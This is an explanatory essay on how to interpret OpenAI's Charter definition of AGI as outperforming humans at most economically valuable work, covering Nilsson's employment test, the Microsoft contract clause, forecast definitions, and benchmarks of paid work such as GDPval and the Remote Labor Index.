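The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is based on how well a system does the work, with no condition about learning, transfer or reliability on easy tasks. Nearly every word in it can reasonably be read in more than one way, although it is shorter than rival definitions and looks easier to check.

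### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. His "employment test" requires AI programs to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces the passage, which lists a sample of 22 jobs, including paralegal, proofreader, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and he answered that humans do all of them.

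Nilsson required only acceptable work, while the Charter requires a machine to outperform humans. His test also has no pass mark, so a machine that can do a tenth of all jobs scores a tenth, whereas OpenAI added a pass mark with the word "most".

*What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, describes a change in Nilsson's test. He first required programs to perform the jobs, then only to be able to automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did. The two versions can give different results, because a hospital, for example, may keep a person in a job that a machine could do if the law requires a licensed professional or patients prefer one. To test capability, MIRI suggests a fixed list of important jobs with a vocational exam for each,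 such as the written and driving tests for a truck driver's licence.

### How autonomous, and better than whom

The Charter does not specify how autonomous a "highly autonomous" system must be. Two programs might draft contracts equally well, but the first works for a lawyer who checks each clause, while the second negotiates with the other party and sends the final version for signature. Complete independence would be an odd requirement, because human employees have managers and ask questions. A more sensible reading is that the system needs no more supervision than a competent person in the same job.

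"Outperform humans" leaves open which humans. A system could be better than a newly hired bookkeeper and worse than an experienced one. The phrase also leaves open whether cost counts. A translation program that makes slightly more mistakes than a professional may still get most of the business if its price is a hundredth of the professional's.

People also work with tools. In 2024 OpenAI told its employees about a five-level scale, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an organisation, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (2024). At the second level, a system solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate "who doesn't have access to any tools". That is a low standard for paid work, since an accountant without a spreadsheet is much easier to beat than one with it. The accountant may now also have an AI model, and if the two together do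 better than the model alone, it is unclear whether the model outperforms humans. None of the five levels was labelled AGI, so the scale didn't settle the question.

### Most of what

"Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be half of the types of task, half of the working hours or half of the pay. Suppose an economy contains 100 types of task, and a system does 60 of them better than people. Those 60 are mostly short, routine and badly paid, so they account for 40% of working hours and 30% of pay.

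| What the evaluator counts | Share the system does better than people | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Types of task | 60% | Yes |
| Working hours | 40% | No |
| Pay | 30% | No |
| Whole jobs, if each combines five types of task at random | About 7% | No |

The system is an AGI by the first count and falls well short by the others. The share of whole jobs is so low because a single task the system can't do is enough to keep a person in the job. This is also true of real jobs, though the true share could be much higher because they don't combine tasks at random.

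The phrase "economically valuable" suggests counting by pay. In this economy, an hour of the work the system does better earns about 36% less than an hour of other work, so counting by pay lowers the system's share from 40% to 30%. But pay depends on scarcity and bargaining power as well as usefulness. If surgeons got a large pay rise, the system's share of pay would fall even though neither the system nor the surgeons had changed. An evaluator could instead count what customers pay for the finished product, but that price includes rent, materials and profit, and someone would have to decide how much of it to assign to each task.

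### What happened to farm work

More than half of England's workers once worked in agriculture, and today about one in a hundred does. Machines now do most of the ploughing, reaping and threshing. They therefore outperform humans at much of what was once economically valuable work, yet nobody calls a combine harvester generally intelligent. The main reason is that farm machines, even driverless ones, do only a few kinds of work, and the economy has moved to other kinds that they can't do.

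An evaluator therefore has to choose whether to measure a system against today's jobs or against the economy after it has adjusted, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on work, including $60 billion on tasks that a new system learns to do at a twentieth of the price. They then buy twice as much of this work for $6 billion and spend the remaining $94 billion on work that only people can do. The system can do 60% of the work by value in the old economy but does only 6% in the new one, even though it does twice as much of this work as people used to do.

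If we count a system's share of valuable work after the economy has adjusted to it, that share can shrink because the system is so good. If AI did all office work for almost nothing while nurses and plumbers remained scarce, nearly all spending on work might go to nurses and plumbers, and the system would never reach half. Mechanised farming's very small share of today's economy is misleading in the same way, because without those machines most of us would have to go back to farm work.

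If AGI is defined by today's jobs, ordinary technical progress could meet the standard. Over fifty years, companies might write separate programs for half of the tasks that people now do, as they have been doing since the 1950s. AGI would then have arrived by that definition, even if no general system had ever existed.

New jobs offer a way to tell these cases apart. Threshing machines couldn't do the factory and office work that farm labourers moved into. Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work* argues that this time is different because many of the jobs that automation creates will also be open to automation. If so, it matters whether the machines can learn the new jobs or need their developers to build another product for each one. An evaluator could check this by testing a system on jobs that appeared after its release. Measuring the share of those jobs it can do, instead of what customers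 spend on them, would also prevent the fall in prices from affecting the result.

### Physical work, unpaid work and work without a market

The Charter's definition makes no exception for physical work. At least eight of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample are mainly physical, including hand packer and farm worker, so a chatbot without a robot body couldn't come close to full marks on his test. Counting physical work also raises the share of other work a system must do better than people. If physical work earns 40% of all pay, a system that can do none of it has to beat people at more than 83% of the remaining work, by pay, to reach half of the total. If the evaluator leaves physical work out, the system has to beat people at only half of the remaining work.

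Defining generality by economically valuable work treats unpaid work inconsistently. A childminder who looks after a neighbour's son does economically valuable work, while the boy's father earns nothing for doing the same on Saturday. Economists sometimes value unpaid work at what it would cost to hire someone to do it. If the definition used that method, cooking, cleaning and care would make up a large part of all work, and today's language models would do worse, because they can plan a meal but can't cook it. If it left unpaid work out, a household could create economically valuable work merely by paying a cleaner to do what its members used to do themselves.

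Some tasks had no market before AI because nobody could do them. Before programs such as AlphaFold, no laboratory could buy predicted structures for millions of proteins. Such predictions are valuable, but "outperform humans" has little meaning for a job that people can hardly do. Counting these tasks could let a narrow system increase its share by creating new markets, while excluding them would leave out some of the most useful things that AI does.

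### Whether the definition measures generality

A system can meet the economic definition without being general in most of the other senses. MIRI imagines researchers combining many of the best narrow programs into one "Kludge AI", which would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. According to MIRI, it wouldn't be generally intelligent, because it wouldn't necessarily solve arbitrary new problems or apply what it learned in one domain to another. But if its developers kept adding specialist programs until the bundle covered most paid work, it would meet the Charter's definition. That definition also refers to "systems" in the plural and doesn't require any single system to do most of the work.

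Nilsson left this question open. In his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), he lists abilities that researchers had tried to program, such as playing games, recognising speech and giving expert judgments, and asks whether some combination of them would add up to human-level AI. Neither the employment test nor a count of tasks can show whether it would.

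MIRI still prefers the employment test to its alternatives, although the Kludge AI could in principle pass it. One reason to accept the test might be that nobody could afford to build such a bundle, since programs for rare tasks wouldn't earn back their cost. A system that did most jobs could therefore probably learn some of them without special preparation. This inference is reasonable, but it is stronger if the test requires 99% of all work than if it requires 51%, because developers can begin with tasks that are common and easy to automate.

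The definition can also exclude systems that are general. A model that could answer any question and learn any skill as fast as a person, but acted only when someone approved each step, would be broad and flexible but not "highly autonomous". An equally capable model that cost $10,000 an hour to run might never compete for ordinary jobs, so whether it qualified would depend on whether cost is part of performance.

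A single human being, the usual example of general intelligence, doesn't meet OpenAI's definition either, because no one is better than other humans at most economically valuable work. A brilliant surgeon, for example, is usually a mediocre plumber. MIRI makes a similar point about its proposed vocational exams, which it calls a bit "unfair" because probably no single person could pass a long list of them. It adds that unusually able people might pass nearly all of the exams if they could spend a whole lifetime training for each. That defence relies on people's capacity to learn, which the exams don't measure.

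### Why an economic definition is still attractive

Definitions based on minds tend to lead to disputes that no one can settle. Rehak's, for example, requires consciousness, which nobody knows how to test for in a machine. People can agree that a machine keeps a company's accounts correctly without agreeing on whether it understands money. *Beyond the Turing Test* replaces the question "can it think" with "can it hold down a job". An employer can answer that from experience, and statistical offices already collect figures on jobs, hours and wages.

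The economic definition also measures the right thing for some purposes. A finance ministry that depends on income tax has to prepare for machines that can replace half the workforce. It makes little difference to the ministry's planning whether these machines are one flexible system with a mind like ours or ten thousand specialised ones, as in the Kludge AI.

However, some of what matters about AI does not depend on its share of paid work. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains this level as the potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Such a model could do great harm even if it outperformed people at only a tiny part of all paid work.

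It is also hard to tell when a machine has met the definition. The replacement of workers is visible, but laws, habits and the cost of reorganising a company can delay it for years after a machine becomes capable of the work. Capability itself has to be tested, and Ernest Davis, in a chapter for the OECD, warns that tests developed to distinguish between human beings can give misleading results for AI. A machine could pass a truck driver's exam without being able to notice smoke in the cab, which examiners don't test because nearly everyone can. Nilsson's change from automation to capability therefore improves the definition but makes it harder to check whether a machine meets it.

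### AGI as a term in a contract

OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft made the meaning of AGI a commercial matter. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Under OpenAI's rules, as Goldman quotes them, its board would determine when it had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover such a system. OpenAI could therefore end valuable rights of its largest backer by applying a definition in which "most" had no agreed meaning.

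In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete condition in 2023. According to the documents it described, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

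A court can apply a sum of money more easily than "most economically valuable work", but the sum has even less to do with generality. A narrow program that chose advertisements could earn $100 billion, while a general system would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. Profits also depend on competition, since a company with several equally good rivals has to lower its prices. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes definitions based on economic effects, like this one, from those based on capabilities. Read strictly, the reported wording combines the two, because it requires the systems to have the ability to generate the profits.

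In October 2025 the companies moved the final decision from OpenAI's board to an independent expert panel, which would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would continue until the panel did so, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on the panel's decision but ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI. The announcement did not name the experts or the test they would apply. An independent panel protects both companies from a self-interested declaration, but its members would still have had to decide what to count.

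The panel soon became unnecessary. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement in which its payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause has been removed, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce reaching AGI.

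The term AGI also came up in court when Elon Musk accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust, partly by violating its mission. OpenAI's Charter states that mission as making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Drew writes in *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* that AGI was present throughout the trial but was not discussed directly.

OpenAI's leaders have used the term "AGI" more loosely than the Charter does. Fortune (2025) contrasts Sam Altman's statement in January 2025 that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI" with his later view that the term isn't useful. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission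 concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Axios reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch didn't include one of the company's own benchmarks of economic work.

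When the contractual clause ended, OpenAI lost one reason to say exactly what it means by AGI, but it still has a financial interest in the term. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh agrees with Altman that AGI is an "irrelevant marketing term", but suggests that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. The Charter's definition has not changed, so outsiders can still compare the company's claims with it once they decide how to interpret it.

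### How the definition moves forecast dates

Forecasters need firmer terms than the Charter's, since otherwise two people can give different dates while expecting the same future. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts called LEAP. For one of its questions, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it fixed most of what the Charter leaves open:

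| | Nilsson's employment test | OpenAI's Charter | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that counts | The jobs people do, including physical ones | Economically valuable work | Every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Share required | No pass mark | "Most" | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation |
| Standard of work | Acceptable | Better than "humans" | Better than the 90th percentile of professionals, as of 2025 |
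| Limit on cost | None | None | Five times the cost of equivalent human labour |

Fixing human performance at its 2025 level is a good way to account for improving tools, because workers who later get better with AI don't raise the standard. The requirement to cover every occupation is strict. A system that outperformed nearly all professionals in 99% of occupations but was a poor psychotherapist would fail it, although it might easily meet the Charter's definition.

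However, the institute's definition is more lenient than the Charter's on physical work. If non-physical occupations earned 45% of all pay, a system could outperform people at all the work in them and still not do most economically valuable work. Its cost limit is also lenient. A system five times as expensive as a worker could qualify, but few employers would choose it unless it was also much faster or better.

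The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens at all, the median date was 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, half of 80%. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would omit both the condition on that date and the demanding definition.

The invented economy with 100 types of task shows how much the forecast date of AGI can depend on the definition alone. Suppose the system's share of hours and its share of pay each rise by four percentage points a year. AGI is already here if measured by types of task, two and a half years away if measured by hours, and five years away if measured by pay. If the forecaster requires 90% of pay, it is fifteen years away.

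AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* analyses surveys that asked AI researchers when it would be feasible to automate all tasks or all occupations. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The corresponding date for automating all occupations was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap must come largely from how the researchers understood the questions, perhaps because "occupation" made them think of a whole person with responsibilities and colleagues. So if two groups' forecasts are based on different definitions, the forecasts alone can't show that one group is more optimistic about the technology.

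To use paid work as a test of generality, an evaluator has to settle the list of jobs, the unit of counting, the human standard, the permitted cost and the permitted supervision before looking at a system's results. A single system is general if it outperforms skilled workers at work that accounts for more than half of all pay, and if it can also take up most jobs that appear later without its developers preparing it for each one. The Charter doesn't include the condition about later jobs, but without it a large enough bundle of specialised programs would pass. A narrow system that looks broad may attempt every job, but it outperforms workers only at tasks that account for a small share of all pay, or it falls behind when the work changes.

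## How much paid work current systems can do

Several research groups have collected samples of paid work and compared AI systems' results with those of professionals. In February 2026 the best system scored 74% on one of these tests and 4% on another. The two tests differ in the jobs they cover, how much help the system gets and the standard for acceptable work.

### GDPval and the comparison with experts

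*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. It covers 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those with at least 60% digital tasks. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment manufacturer, and another is to compile a report on an insurance claim from two investigators' notes. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

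OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and used them for its main results. An expert in the occupation reads the request and ranks unlabelled results from a professional and from one or more models. Each comparison takes over an hour. The blinding isn't perfect, since Grok's results occasionally included its name. The best of the seven models in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

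These percentages include ties, so a model equal to the experts would score slightly above 50%. If graders called 14% of comparisons between two equally good professionals a tie, each would win 43% and so win or tie 57%. Claude Opus 4.1 was still behind the experts by this standard. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%, so graders preferred its work more than twice as often as the expert's.

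This result is impressive, but the tasks are of a favourable kind. The model can get nearly everything it needs from the prompt, the attached files and the web, and it delivers its work once, without questions or revisions. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people.

The score also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Other experts re-examined cases in which GPT-5 had lost to the professional. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

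Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version, called GDPval-AA. As Brand and Burnham describe it, an AI judge compares models' results on the public tasks, and the comparisons produce Elo ratings like those of chess players. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the second version of the test. On the usual Elo scale, this means the judge would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. The ratings don't show whether either model is better than an expert, because the human professionals' work isn't part of the comparison.

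Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, so it may have lost points by stopping too early. On a separate test of projects that last several weeks, Astra gained about 90 points on Sol. OpenAI's launch tables for Astra don't include a score for GDPval itself.

### The spread across occupations

GDPval's results by occupation are better evidence about generality than its overall score, because an average can hide complete failures. In the original paper, several models were close to parity with the experts in some occupations, while in others every model had a low win rate. The strongest models came closest to parity in the government, retail trade and wholesale trade sectors. Models from different developers had some of the same gaps, so one developer's choices can't explain all of them. The shared gaps could come from similar training data or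 from features of the work that make it hard for any language model.

The figures for individual occupations are rough because each depends on only five tasks, so one unusual task can change a result by up to 20 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on formats such as PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 did best on plain text. Occupations require different types of files, so a low score may reflect badly formatted slides rather than a poor grasp of the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its files before delivering them, and made some changes to its harness, the share of its PowerPoint files with severe formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The new prompt also raised its win rate by five percentage points.

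Progress, at least, seems broad. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of occupational tasks. They found continuous improvement across many kinds of work and little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. But they included only text tasks that a language model could attempt, so their results can't reveal gaps in other work. The "contingent" explanation of the general factor also predicts broad improvement, because developers could be paying to improve many separate skills at once.

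### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring whether a client could replace a freelancer with an AI system. It contains 240 completed projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. One project was a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds, and another was an arrangement of a song for particular instruments. The projects took professionals a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

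Three evaluators compare the AI's result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every result in the first round was a failure, which made agreement easier. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI results become more complex.

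At launch in October 2025, the best system, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Its share by value was lower, at $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, because it succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI results and missing parts in 35.7%. In one case, a system delivered about eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
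|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The latest figure is second-hand, from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article about the ranking of 10 November. Claude Opus 5.5 came second in that ranking with 21.3%, and GPT-6 Astra had 20.8%. The record therefore depends on one model far ahead of the rest. Astra's result also shows that near-perfect play in ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games doesn't carry over directly to commissioned work.

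Some of the increase came from giving the models more time, better tools and larger budgets. According to Brand and Burnham, the systems in the original evaluation had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving each model up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second AI agent that criticised the work until the first had improved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whereas Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a limit of $30 for the original set-up. The new scores are a better measure of what the models can do, but the table doesn't show how much the models themselves improved.

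One project from the July evaluation shows why human judges are still necessary. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator and a crude 3D model that looked quite different. Someone had to open the 3D file to discover the mismatch. The Center for AI Safety had built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human ratings of earlier models, but the judge estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. GDPval-AA's ratings, which also come from an AI judge, may likewise be more useful for ranking models than for judging absolute quality.

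### Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, tried to cover more of the economy. With over 250 experts, they collected 1,490 tasks from 55 fields of non-physical work, based on the US government's classification of occupations. The experts submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. One example of a suitable task is moving a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. Software checks most of the results against the expert's own. By the project's own count, which used a language model to help match the categories, GDPval covers only 16 of the 55 fields and the RLI only 14.

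The best combination in the paper, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, fully completed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% in the easiest of three groups and none in the hardest. With credit for partly completed tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 both averaged roughly 55 to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but below 25% in education. Sun and colleagues suspect that the models' training included many more tool-use exercises in fields close to programming than in specialised professions.

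OpenAI later reported a score of 59.3% for Astra on this test. This score is not comparable with the earlier 24.0%, because the two tables must differ in their scoring or set-up. Fable 5 scored 48.7% in OpenAI's table, but Sun and colleagues found that it fully completed only 22.0% of tasks. Comparisons within OpenAI's table are safer, and there Astra has a small lead over Claude Opus 5, which scored 55.5%.

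*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) samples a much smaller part of office work. It takes routine processes in sales, marketing, operations, customer support, finance and human resources from patterns at Zapier, a company that sells automation software. A task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging program. The system has to find the right commands, follow a written policy and leave the correct data in each program. The scoring also checks for actions the system should not have taken, such as emailing the whole company to make sure the right person gets the message (Zapier, *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*).

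Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench in OpenAI's table and 69% in Artificial Analysis's version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 18.1% and 60%. Artificial Analysis's *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) defines its score as the share of objectives a model completes without breaking a rule, which differs from the score on Zapier's leaderboard. The scoring method can greatly change the result. For example, a model that met seven out of ten objectives in every task would score 70% if the evaluator counted objectives and zero if the evaluator counted finished tasks.

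### Why the scores differ so much

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) recommends that designers of such tests specify the activity the test represents, the setting, the product the system must deliver and which part of that product the score covers. Four of the tests differ in nearly all of these respects. One of them, APEX-Agents, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

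| Test | Information supplied | Time for a professional | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | What the task needs and little else | About 7 hours | An expert prefers the result or calls it a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | The necessary files among many irrelevant ones | About 2 hours | An AI judge finds the required facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | The brief and necessary files | About 29 hours | A reasonable client would accept the result | 4% (February 2026) |
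| Agents' Last Exam | A full description, input files and software | Hours to weeks | The result earns full credit | 24% (June 2026) |

Tasks are easier when the context is supplied in advance. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), which presents a newer test of long professional tasks, GDPval's expert graders considered 89% of its public tasks well specified. A manager's instructions are often less complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the context for itself. Irrelevant files may have a similar effect in APEX-Agents, but the low score on that test doesn't prove this, since its designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

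Task length is a less consistent explanation. On GDPval, win rates were highest for tasks that took a professional under two hours and declined steadily as tasks got longer. On the RLI, success didn't fall as the professional's working time increased. The Center for AI Safety found that models still failed at some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but took minutes to finish some digital art and programming jobs that would take a person hours. A longer task within one type of office work usually contains more of the same difficulties, but across many kinds of work, the hours a person needs depend partly on slow manual steps that may be easy for a model.

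The same work can score differently depending on whether partial credit counts. On the easiest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex earned an average of 64.7% of the credit but fully completed only 38.1% of them. A client may have little use for a nearly finished 3D model if the missing part is hard to add.

The choice of occupations also has a large effect on results. RLI evaluators inspect the work in a web viewer, so Mazeika and colleagues left out work such as back-end programming, which nobody can judge by looking or listening. Brand and Burnham point out that this tilts the test towards multimedia, which models generally handle less well than text. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which favours the models. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds a wider mismatch between the work that tests for AI agents cover and the areas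 where most labour and economic value lie.

All these tests omit much of what people do at work. The RLI excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, so it can't include tutoring or project management. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the RLI would not mean AI could take over whole professions. They expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time delegating them and checking the results.

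### Reliability over long tasks

An employer needs to know how often a system fails as well as what it can do at its best. METR compares models by their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50% success rate, but about 3 hours for an 80% success rate.

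METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust, so the May figure is best read as a lower bound for the strongest models. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the result doesn't show that the model can do 16 hours of bookkeeping or architecture. The Center for AI Safety tried the same kind of analysis on the RLI, but it fitted the data poorly because success didn't decline with task length.

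A simple calculation shows why long tasks can be difficult even for a system that rarely makes mistakes. If a task has n steps, and each one succeeds with probability p independently of the others, then

chance of completing every step correctly = pⁿ

A system that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, the chance rises to about 82%. A small improvement in each step can therefore greatly increase the number of finished tasks, which may partly explain how scores like the RLI's can rise so quickly.

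The steps in real tasks are not independent. A system can notice and correct its errors, and if it corrects half of them, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 2.5% and the chance of completing a 20-step task rises from 36% to about 60%. Some tasks also suit a model better than others. If it makes no mistakes in half of its 20-step tasks and succeeds at 90% of steps in the other half, its average is still 95% per step, but it completes about 56% of the tasks. Dependence can also lower the chance of success, for example if the system loses track of earlier decisions as a project grows and later steps become harder.

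METR's two figures for Mythos Preview are consistent with uneven abilities. If the model failed at a constant rate per hour of work, a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task would imply an 80% chance of completing one of about 5 hours, but METR's figure is about 3 hours. Some fairly short tasks must therefore be much harder for the model than their length suggests. With a general system whose abilities were even, a user could predict success from a task's size and difficulty. Here the user also has to know which tasks are hard for this model in particular.

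### From measured ability to actual use

Stanford HAI reports that close to 53% of people had adopted generative AI within three years of it reaching the mass market, faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. Firms have been slower to adopt it. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms that reported using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). These adoption rates don't measure how much work AI does, since a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a company that automates its accounts each count once.

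When AI speeds up a task, the output of finished products may not rise as much. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on software development. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If writing code takes 36% of the time needed to release a program, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, output rises by only about 30%. The rest of the time goes to work such as deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing on changes. Some of the extra code may also be code that nobody needed.

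Checking takes time too. For someone who tries a model once and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's own time

where w is the chance that the model's result is good enough. On GDPval's public tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a model's result. GPT-5 took only about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 39%, so the expected total was about 360 minutes. The model was 90 times as fast as the expert, but the expert finished only 1.12 times as fast with its help. With the older GPT-4o, whose w was 12.5%, the expert would have been better off without it. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic because an expert could repair a poor draft instead of starting again, but it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

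Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence that AI systems are narrow. Laws and the cost of reorganising a company can also delay it. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers also took years or decades to spread through the economy. Electricity spread slowly despite having many uses. Rapid adoption is equally weak evidence of generality, since a narrow product such as a pocket calculator can become popular quickly. Failed trials would be better evidence if companies recorded which tasks the system could not do.

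Changes in spending are hard to interpret for a similar reason. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. If clients spend more on freelancers who use AI, total freelance spending could grow even while AI takes over some tasks.

To test generality on paid work, an evaluator should draw whole assignments from many occupations and give the system only the information a new employee or contractor would receive. People who buy such work should then decide whether to accept the results. A system is general by this test if they accept its work about as often as a competent professional's in nearly every occupation, including on long assignments. A narrow system that only looks broad may have a good average because it does well at a few kinds of work or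 because clients have already done the hard part of defining the task. The best system of November 2026 met the professional's standard on about two fifths of the RLI's projects, far more than any system a year earlier.

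## The argument that current models are already general

Few people could complete two fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index either. Some researchers argue that critics hold machines to a higher standard than they hold people, and that language models are already generally intelligent by the standard people apply to each other.

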